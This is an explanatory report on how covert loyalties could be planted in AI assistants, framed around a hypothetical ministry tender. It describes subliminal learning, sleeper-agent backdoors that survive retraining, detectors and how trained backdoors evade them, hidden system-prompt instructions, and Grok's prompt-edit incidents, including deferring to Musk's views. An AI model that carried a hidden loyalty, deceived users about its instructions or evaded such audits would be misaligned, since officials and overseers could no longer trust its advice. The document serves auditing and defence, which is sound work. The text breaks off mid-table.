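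Subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model, according to Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports only that the effect is most consistent when they do. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why a shared base matters. It traces the trait to a single direction in the model's internal values. Adding that direction to an untouched model produced the trait, and removing it from the student almost eliminated it. A model with unrelated weights would presumably not represent the trait along the same direction. A supplier who uses one version of a model to write training examples for the next may meet the shared-base condition without meaning to.

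It is doubtful how much of a loyalty subliminal learning could transfer. In open models, Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and, with adapters, depended on the rank. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the original model's 8.9%. An auditor should therefore test the assistant with the system prompt used in deployment. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, but Cloud and colleagues also found it in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them.

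The student may also learn the topic without the attitude. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. Asked which animal they loved, the first group named cats in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Students did learn the attitude towards the colour crimson, naming it as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. In the ministry's case, numbers from a model loyal to Alder might make the student mention Alder more often without making it reliably take Alder's side.

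Amjith and colleagues compared the weight changes in each student's adapter with the directions the base model uses for particular words, and identified the hidden trait in nearly every student. An auditor might therefore find a trait by examining the adapter, even when no reader could detect it in the numbers.

### Can more training remove it?

Fine-tuning a suspect model again on clean examples can fail to remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise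 their triggers better, as Huang, Puri and colleagues recount in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026).

Later work was more encouraging about detection. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that it could use a sleeper agent's internal activations to detect when the model was about to misbehave. The detector was a direction in the activations, found by comparing two short texts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. Given one prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour and one that would not, the detector ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the signal was unusually easy to find, and Anthropic warned that the way it had inserted the backdoors might explain this.

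Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner gets them to output fragments of those examples and tests which fragments cause abnormal behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Microsoft says the scanner is less suited to triggers that lead to varied outputs. This is a serious drawback for finding loyalties, because a model that favours Alder might respond to any tender and write something different each time.

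A looser search may be more useful here, since a hint about the trigger's subject would at least help an auditor decide where to look. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases about deployment in a model whose trigger was a deployment tag, although none of those phrases activated the backdoor.

Huang and colleagues tried to remove unknown backdoors from agents built from an 8-billion-parameter model. They installed a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trained it away, hoping that the unknown one would go too. Across 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals, and training it away removed almost all the rest, though some internal traces of the original trigger remained. When a model had several backdoors from the start, installing the new one erased only about 36% of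 them.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) also reports large reductions with a similar method, but it assumes the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, such as answer harmful requests. Someone cleaning the ministry's assistant would have to guess that the problem was favouritism in tenders. Neither study tested whether a loyalty can be removed, and a loyalty might be harder to erase than a link between a trigger and one action.

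### Who checks a shared adapter?

The ministry's contractor may not have trained the adapter. Lelle (2026) notes in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that public sites such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of adapters uploaded by users. People often merge and deploy these after only a quick test. Someone who downloads an adapter can check the base model against its published hash, but has no independent way to verify who trained the adapter or on what data.

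Hugging Face, the hosting site, scans files for malware, leaked passwords and keys, and unsafe pickle files, according to its *Hub documentation*. It also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Pickle is a common format for storing weights, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code. These checks protect the computer that opens the file. An adapter that favours Alder can pass them all because it contains only numbers, no code.

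Researchers have therefore tried to detect backdoored adapters from their weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) measured several properties of each adapter, including how far its changes were concentrated in a few directions. A simple link between a trigger and a response tends to produce this concentration. The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of three small model families. However, the backdoors used only two triggers, both of which also appeared in the detector's training set, and none was designed to evade detection.

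Lelle's results suggest that detectors based on an adapter's weights may not transfer well between models. One measure of the weights separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did only somewhat better than chance on a related model with 7 billion. A detector that ran the adapters on test phrases worked on both models without adjustment.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, found an even larger gap. Bulut tested a backdoor that made a very small coding model send web requests to the wrong host. A second language model reviewed the fine-tuning, using a one-page summary of the weight changes and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. From the summary alone, the reviewing model caught 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, but it caught none of 48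 backdoored adapters. When given the changes each adapter made to the coding model's predictions on six sample tasks instead, it caught 41 of the 48.

The failure on adapters is hard to reconcile with the success of Amjith and colleagues, who also read adapter weights. The difference may be because a general fondness for cats affects the model's computation on almost every token, while a backdoor affects it only after the trigger appears. If so, a loyalty that is active in every tender might be easier to read from the weights than one activated by a password.

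An attacker who knows the method can also evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights of all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested. But in eight models trained to evade the method, its overall ranking no longer put the trigger first.

None of these detectors has a published result on an adapter that carries a loyalty. A brief like the one in Bulut's experiment would still help detect one. When the brief listed the redirect as intended, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, so the method can distinguish a change the customer ordered from one it did not. The ministry could state in its brief that it wanted a new report format and no preference among bidders.

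If the adapter is still a separate file, the auditor can also run the same two bids with it attached and detached, swapping the firms' names each time. A lean toward Alder that appears only with the adapter attached must depend on the adapter, and the ministry can remove that lean by no longer loading the file. Once someone has merged the adapter into the base model, the auditor needs a trusted copy of the original to make the same comparison.

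## How does a system prompt steer a model, and who can see it?

A contractor who wants the ministry's assistant to favour Alder may be able to achieve this with a sentence in the system prompt, without training the model. The model receives these standing instructions and the official's question as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each message starts and which role it belongs to. Every logit depends on all the tokens so far, so a sentence at the top can influence each word of the answer.

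Nothing in this computation forces the model to put the system prompt first. Developers train that priority into the weights, and researchers call the resulting order of precedence the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version, in which messages from OpenAI outrank those from the company using its model, which outrank the user's, which outrank the results of tools. They define it as a narrowing set of permitted answers. Let $P_0$ be the set of every possible answer, and let $A_i$ be the answers that satisfy the $i$-th role, counting down from the top. Then

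$$P_i = P_{i-1}\cap A_i \quad\text{unless that set is empty, in which case}\quad P_i = P_{i-1}$$

Suppose the contractor instructs the model to recommend Alder unless Birch is at least 10% cheaper, and Birch is 5% cheaper. If the official asks which bid is better value, naming Alder both follows the instruction and answers the question. If the official asks for a ranking on price alone, no answer can do both, and the model should follow the contractor. When a preference is hidden, people will usually ask the first kind of question, because they have no reason to contradict an instruction they do not know about.

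To strengthen the hierarchy, Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning. Each task had a high-priority instruction, a short program to grade the answer, and a gap for a conflicting message. A second model filled the gap, checked whether its message had worked, and revised it. The average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The training included tasks named "avoid-competitors" and "hide-system". Such training protects a deploying company's instructions from users who try to subvert them, and it would protect a hidden instruction to favour Alder equally well.

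Models still follow this priority imperfectly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give too much weight to a user's request. In the OpenAI experiment, the score for conflicts between OpenAI's messages and the deploying company's stayed at 86%.

### Who can write and read each layer

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out who has authority over what, calls a customer who builds on the API a "developer". In the ministry's case, the developer would be the contractor.

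| Layer, highest authority first | Who writes it | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Root rules | OpenAI, in the Model Spec and more detailed policies | Anyone, though some detailed policies are private |
| System message | OpenAI | OpenAI; the contractor and the official may not know it exists |
| Developer message | The contractor | The contractor, and OpenAI's servers, which process it |
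| User message | The official | The official, and whoever runs the layers above |

Default guidelines and tool results rank below these. Any of the parties can override the guidelines, and tool results have no authority of their own. Anthropic similarly ranks itself first, then operators (the companies that build on its models), then users.

An instruction's authority comes from the role of the message it appears in, not from who wrote it. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one message can contain several instructions, while models learn fewer than five privilege levels, which are fixed during training. If a technician at the contractor adds a line about Alder to a prompt the ministry approved, the model has no separate, lower privilege level for that line.

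OpenAI's Model Spec restricts a loyalty in the weights more than one in a prompt. Its root-level rules allow a model to pursue only goals that follow from the spec and the applicable instructions, and forbid it to steer users toward paid plans for OpenAI's benefit. But a contractor's system prompt is itself an applicable instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant steers customers toward the shop's own products. In another, an assistant argues against affirmative action because the deploying company told it to, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction.

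One safeguard forbids a model from quietly applying higher-level instructions in a way that would mislead the user. But it exempts instructions explicitly marked as confidential, and someone hiding a loyalty would presumably mark them that way. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit some intentional deception, but enforcement depends on someone noticing the deception.

### One edit changes every new conversation

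The serving software typically stores the prompt as text and copies it into each new conversation. Once somebody saves a new version, it shapes the answers to every request that uses that prompt. In the notation used earlier, this changes $s$ but not $\theta_k$, so the hash of the weights file stays the same.

Companies value this speed. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) recounts that OpenAI edited a system prompt to quickly reduce GPT-4o's excessive flattery of users, and that xAI revised Grok's published instructions several times within a week in July 2025. The same speed makes a loyalty easy to remove. The contractor's technician could add a line on the morning of a tender and delete it that evening, and an auditor who arrived the next day would need a log of past versions to find it.

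### What changed when information moved into the system prompt

*Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of what a hidden sentence can do. The researchers tested six commercial models, one larger and one smaller from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 50 descriptions of people, such as "socialist", "Christian" or "union leader". The description of the user appeared either in the system prompt or in the user's message. In two other conditions, the model received only hints of the user's identity through tastes and habits, and in a control condition it received no information about the user.

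In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each kind of reader. A separate program scored how negative each text was. If $s_{i,j}$ is the score when the model describes group $j$ to reader $i$, the bias for that group is

$$B_j=\max_i s_{i,j}-\min_i s_{i,j}$$

so a model that described centrists the same way to everyone would score zero. The researchers averaged this over the groups and subtracted the result for the user's message from the result for the system prompt.

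| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

The system prompt produced a larger bias than the user's message in every model except GPT-4o mini, where the two were almost equal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who draw on ideas from left and right when the user's message identified them as a socialist, but when the system prompt supplied the same fact, the model wrote that centrists uphold a status quo that exploits workers.

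The second experiment is closer to a tender, because the models ranked four cases in order of priority in each of 40 scenarios, including organ transplants and disaster relief. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, stating the identity outright in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the control than stating it in the user's message. When the identity was only hinted at, the user's message moved the larger models' rankings further than the system prompt did.

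Position may not explain the whole difference, because the wording also varied. The user's message only stated an identity, while the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A cleaner test would have put identical sentences in both places. The experiment does show that a sentence the user never sees can change both the tone of an answer and the order of a ranking. However, nobody was trying to install a loyalty, and the models are old by late-2026 standards.

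Neumann and colleagues also say that such a bias is hard to trace, because each company in the supply chain sees only the instructions it added. None can easily tell whether its own text, someone else's, or the combination is responsible. The researchers want audits to cover system prompts as well as training data and outputs.

### What users know and want to know

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts. Only 11.9% had been unaware that such instructions existed, while 43.1% knew of them and 45% had suspected they existed. These figures probably overstate public awareness, because people can easily report a past suspicion once a survey has explained the idea, and 44% of the participants used AI at least daily. The official could also know that a prompt exists without knowing whether it mentions Alder.

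Most participants (89%) wanted some transparency, although 73% accepted that releasing prompts could create security risks. They disagreed about its form, with 27% preferring the full text and 23% a summary. Sixty percent wanted the information when they first used a system, and 55% wanted it when the system was updated. A notice at each update would matter most for a covert loyalty, because someone might add the instruction long after the ministry had approved the assistant. While 79% wanted some control over the prompt, only 8% wanted to edit it without restriction.

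### What a published prompt proves

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its chat products in August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). xAI has published prompts for Grok in a code repository. Microsoft publishes templates for its customers, but the prompts customers use may differ. OpenAI's Model Spec is public, but under it models should keep the wording of system and developer messages private by default.

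The published text can be a small part of what a model receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and the prompt updates do not apply to its API. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks these texts, reports other gaps in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). Anthropic does not publish the prompts for two of its agent products, Claude Cowork and Claude Code. The published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet the model could describe the rules for using it. When Willison asked where the rules came from, the model answered that the software adds blocks of text for each feature that is switched on.

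Even if a company publishes a complete system prompt on a web page, readers cannot verify that its software uses that prompt. The software might add a sentence, use another version for some customers, or have changed since the page went up. The ministry's assistant would be even harder to check, because it would probably reach the model through the API and run on an unpublished prompt written by the contractor.

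Publishing a system prompt makes lying about it riskier. Employees can compare the dated, published text with the one in use, and a mismatch would be strong evidence of concealment. Outsiders can also follow changes. Willison keeps a public history of Claude's prompts and has an OpenAI model summarise each revision, partly because Claude's own prompt might influence its summaries.

### Prompts that users extract

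When companies don't publish their system prompts, users try to get the model to repeat them. Neumann, Pi and Singh drew on several large public collections of prompts obtained this way for their study of 1,309 prompts. They could check some of the prompts against the code of open-source products, but this check isn't possible for closed products.

When a user tries to extract a system prompt, the model may leave parts out, paraphrase, or invent something plausible. It may also have instructions to conceal the text, and OpenAI's rules allow a model to lie as a last resort to protect instructions explicitly marked as confidential. Extraction may get harder as training improves. In one test, users tried to extract a secret answer from a maths tutor's system prompt, and the training described by Guo and colleagues raised the share of failed attempts from 96% to 99%.

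An extracted text can also be accurate but come from somewhere other than the system prompt. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its values. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts that the document was not in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. Asking again in a fresh conversation and comparing the results, the usual informal check, would not necessarily have revealed this, since a model can also recite a memorised text consistently. An extracted line about Alder would therefore be a good reason to demand the stored prompt, but would not prove that the line was in it.

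### An instruction compared with a trained disposition

An instruction in a system prompt has to be put into words and fit in the context. The nine official Anthropic prompts in the 2026 study averaged 11,714 characters, or very roughly 3,000 tokens. The document that Weiss extracted, which Anthropic later released as Claude's constitution, is more than 35,000 tokens long. Training can put a long document into the weights without taking up any of the context. It can do the same with thousands of examples of a preference that nobody could easily describe. Models also often struggle to follow complex instructions in long conversations. But an instruction to favor one road builder needs only a sentence, and a capable model can work out how to apply it.

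The model must also be willing to follow the instruction. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, and that safety and ethics should generally come before helpfulness to the companies that deploy it. A model that behaved this way might refuse to praise Alder falsely, or tell the official that it could not give a neutral comparison. But the constitution also asks Claude to respect operators' reasonable product decisions without requiring a justification, and a preference for one supplier can look like such a decision. These passages describe what Anthropic intends and don't show how often a current model would refuse. Training a loyalty into the weights could avoid refusals by changing what the model is willing to do.

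The instruction is hard to hide mainly because it is readable text. The model may repeat it to any user who asks, and an auditor who obtains the complete context can read it without the model's cooperation. The auditor can then delete the line and run the same two bids again. A disposition in the weights has no such line to read or delete, and the loyal models that Lamerton and Roger trained seldom revealed theirs when asked directly.

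## What happened when Grok's instructions were changed?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People use it in an app and on Musk's social network, X, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply. Several times in 2025, changes to its instructions produced answers so strange that users and reporters investigated, and xAI then explained what had gone wrong. Much of what the public knows about the causes comes from those explanations, which outsiders cannot check against the company's logs.

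### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

Within about a week of Grok 3's release, a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of its instructions. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported that the instructions included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Of the 2025 changes, this one comes closest to a covert loyalty, because it protected two named people and few users would have read it.

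Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee made the edit without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the edit once users pointed it out. He argued that the system was working as it should, since xAI let users read its prompts. His argument holds for discovering the edit, but by his own account one person could change the live prompt without a colleague's approval.

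Removing the line may not have fully restored the old answers. When Nolan put the question to Grok in February, it still answered that Musk amplifies disinformation. In tests in April, however, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may also have used fine-tuning or adjusted output probabilities. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a request for transparency about such controls. An ordinary model update or different search results could also explain the change.

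### 14 May 2025: the "unauthorized modification"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. For several hours, the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the behaviour, and CNBC reproduced it.

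The next night, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. Whoever made the change had bypassed the review process. xAI did not name the person, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that the company also did not explain how they had such extensive access or why nobody noticed at first.

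The day before, Musk had shared a post claiming that rows of crosses in South Africa each stood for a murdered white farmer, and Grok had corrected the claim when users asked about it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* speculates that Musk was behind the edit, but says it has no proof and that employees may have wanted to bias Grok towards their boss's views. If employees did this unasked, Grok briefly promoted Musk's views without his having ordered it. An auditor who finds that a system favours someone should therefore not assume that this person arranged it.

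The edit may also have done more than its author intended. On 15 May, Grok questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. A copy of the temporary prompt that users got from Grok includes an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. According to The Decoder, Grok may have applied this instruction to the Holocaust as well. The copy is unverified, and xAI did not say whether the two episodes were connected.

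xAI made three promises after this incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### July 2025: retired instructions return

On the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. The new instructions were to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness the same day, and many people thought that line had caused the behavior.

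xAI later gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the model had restored old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and identified three passages. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In threads that contained extremist posts, Grok copied the extremism. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

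The timing fits this account, since the published lines had been in force since the weekend and the outbreak followed the code update. But both sets of instructions were active on 8 July, and nobody outside xAI has repeated the ablations. Musk also blamed the model's weights, writing in a 12 July post that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming from the foundation model (quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, 2025). The two explanations are compatible, because an instruction to match a thread's tone can only draw out language the model has already learned.

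Nobody appears to have wanted this result, so it was not a loyalty. But it shows that text can reach the model through a software update that nobody regards as a change to the prompt.

xAI's intentional edits also had measurable effects. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts xAI had used at different dates, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. By 11 July, the edits had moved more than half the answers to the right, while about a third had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers. This is better evidence than the incidents themselves that the wording of the prompt was responsible, because the reporters varied the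 prompt on purpose.

Musk was open about wanting such changes. WBUR (2025) reported that after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised in a post to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates. A user who hadn't seen the post might still have taken the new answer for the model's neutral judgement.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

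xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The displayed reasoning showed Grok searching X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel".

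This case is hard to classify because the behaviour depended on several parts of the system at once:

- The system prompt told the model that it was Grok 4, built by xAI. For controversial questions that needed a search, it asked for sources representing all sides, and it did not mention Musk.
- The model had presumably learned in training that Musk owns xAI. When asked for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and looked for what its owner or maker had said.
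- The search tool could filter posts by author, so Grok could fetch Musk's posts directly. Its instructions, as Grok repeated them to Willison, did not mention Musk either.
- The results then entered the context, where they could influence the answer.

Users found the behaviour because the app displayed Grok's searches. An auditor would not have found it by reading the prompt or by testing the model with search switched off.

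Small changes to the question made a large difference. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran a wider search and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Another user who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". Willison thought there was a good chance the behaviour was unintended.

xAI said much the same on 15 July, explaining that the model had searched for Musk's or the company's views in order to align itself with the company. The fix was a new line in the prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Neumann and colleagues reproduce the same line from an edit to the prompt of the bot on X, dated 12 July. A developer's comment in the prompt also promised a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4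 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

If xAI's account is right, this was not a covert loyalty in the strict sense, because nobody installed it deliberately. The erratic results and the absence of Musk's name from the instructions support that account. They do not rule out that training had rewarded agreement with Musk, and xAI had not published a system card, where developers usually describe a model's training and tests. If xAI had knowingly left the behaviour in place, the case would have resembled that of the supplier who notices its assistant's bias toward Alder and keeps it.

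### Later cases, to late 2026

In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. It called him the greatest person in modern history. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that it also called him a better film star than Tom Cruise. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to manipulate the model, but did not explain how users' seemingly straightforward questions were adversarial. The output looked more like devotion to one person than anything in the earlier incidents, but the cause is unknown. In August 2026, Grok falsely accused Musk himself. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes the accusation to text planted by outsiders.

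In an October 2026 study, shortly before the US midterm elections, the research group Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University compared Grok 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They asked both models through their APIs whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each, and insisted on one name. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the counts from the published data, and *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (Begeek, 2026) reports a smaller test without search.

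| Test | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Search on, 479 races, 1,437 answers per model | Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers that chose a major party (92%); 375 refusals | Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 such answers (97%); 313 refusals |
| Search off, 30 races | 27 refusals, 3 Democrats | 5 refusals, 24 Democrats, 1 Republican |
| Search off, candidates and parties listed, 479 races | Refused all three times in 441 races | Refused all three times in 43 races |

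Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is largely in its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it finds. The Grok results support the conclusion about Grok, although a refusal doesn't show that a model has no preference. Switching off search for GPT rules out only one of the other possible causes of its preference. The results don't show that either company installed a preference, and both companies' chat apps refused to answer the same question.

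The researchers also found that a request to Grok's API contained about 1,240 tokens that they had not written and could neither see nor remove. These tokens may be hidden instructions or something as ordinary as a description of the search tool. xAI has openly added text to API requests before, and the prompts it had published by November 2025 included one for this purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

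### Did xAI keep its promises?

xAI did publish prompts on GitHub in May 2025, but within two months the published record proved incomplete. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked through its history for the line about offending the politically correct, which xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts. It had never appeared there. He concluded that xAI was updating the collection by hand, and recommended that its software publish each new prompt automatically.

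xAI was still unusually open for the industry. Of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison, only xAI and Anthropic published the system prompts of their leading products. xAI seems to have become less open since then. In September 2026, its GitHub page listed the Grok prompts as last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated other projects that same month. xAI released new versions of Grok in the meantime, and they probably did not all use the old prompts unchanged.

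Less is known about the promised review and monitoring. In July 2025, xAI noticed the bad replies in the morning, but the bot kept posting text until the afternoon. Checks on prompt edits may not have covered the code update that caused the replies. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that xAI's AI-written encyclopedia had stopped reviewing edits without announcing it, though this is only weak evidence of how the company handles review.

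### How much the cases prove

If xAI's accounts of February and May are accurate, one person, or at most a small group, was able to change how a widely used chatbot behaved without altering its weights, and the company's review did not prevent it. A contractor's assurance that it reviews prompt changes is therefore worth little to the ministry unless the software blocks unapproved changes.

The cases do not show a lasting, concealed loyalty. Users could get Grok to repeat its instructions, and they noticed the changes within hours or days. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* also notes that Grok had often contradicted Musk, including on immigration and transgender issues.

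But crude changes are the ones most likely to become known. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the public learns of 90% of crude edits and 5% of subtle ones. If the two kinds were equally common, about 95% of the known cases would still be crude, because

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.05}\approx 0.947$$

The chance that all three known cases would be crude is then $0.947^3$, or about 85%. If subtle edits never happened, it would be 100%. The three crude cases are therefore only very slight evidence against subtle edits. Because of the selection effect, the record cannot rule out such edits, but the effect is no reason to believe that anyone has made one.

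All these cases come from xAI, but that does not establish that its controls were worse than other companies'. xAI did not stop users from reading Grok's prompt, and the bot's replies on X are public. A similar edit would be harder to notice at a company that keeps its prompts and conversations private.

Regular testing would make detecting such changes less dependent on luck. *Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a statistical audit for ideological bias and tests it on Grok 4's published prompt, comparing the original with a version edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method appeared to work on this long, realistic prompt, but the experiment used only one, fairly strong edit.

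Auditors also need old answers to compare with new ones. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same conversations. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question, whereas Grok 4.3 took one with 34% of strongly liberal users. Grok 4.3 still adapted its answers on abortion to conservative users but no longer to liberal ones. The data don't show why Grok changed, and Grok 3 is no longer available for further tests.

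## Can a loyalty sit in the documents a chatbot retrieves?

Users found Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump because Grok would repeat its prompt. Someone who controls the search can leave out the same sources before the model reads anything, so there is no instruction in the prompt for users to find.

### How retrieval works

Many assistants look things up before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In the ministry's case, software first splits each document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A smaller model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. The software stores these vectors in an index.

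When the official asks which firm is more reliable, the embedding model turns the question into a vector $\mathbf q$ as well, and the software compares it with the vector $\mathbf p$ of each passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf q,\mathbf p)=\frac{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf p}{\|\mathbf q\|\,\|\mathbf p\|}$$

This score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software takes the $K$ passages with the highest scores and adds them to the context alongside the question. Some products fetch saved notes about the user in much the same way.

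In a web search, the model usually rewrites the question as one or more search queries, and a ranking program may weigh a page's date or reputation as well as its similarity to the query. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the search data that ChatGPT's website sent to the browser for four versions, from 5.2 to 5.5. In the runs they could observe, the Instant versions of 5.3 and 5.5 never searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, about two thirds of those runs searched only in English. If the ministry's local press covers Birch in the national language and international trade magazines cover Alder in English, searching only in English could alone lead the model to retrieve more about Alder than about Birch.

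### Five passages about two road builders

Suppose the index holds five relevant passages, all of them true. The software ranks each one by

$$\text{score}=\text{sim}+w\,r$$

where $r$ is a recency score between 0 and 1, and $w$ is the weight that someone has given to recency. The model reads the top three passages and sides with the firm that most of them favour. The numbers are invented.

| Passage | Favours | sim | $r$ | Score at $w=0.1$ | Score at $w=0.3$ |
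|---|---|---|---|---|---|
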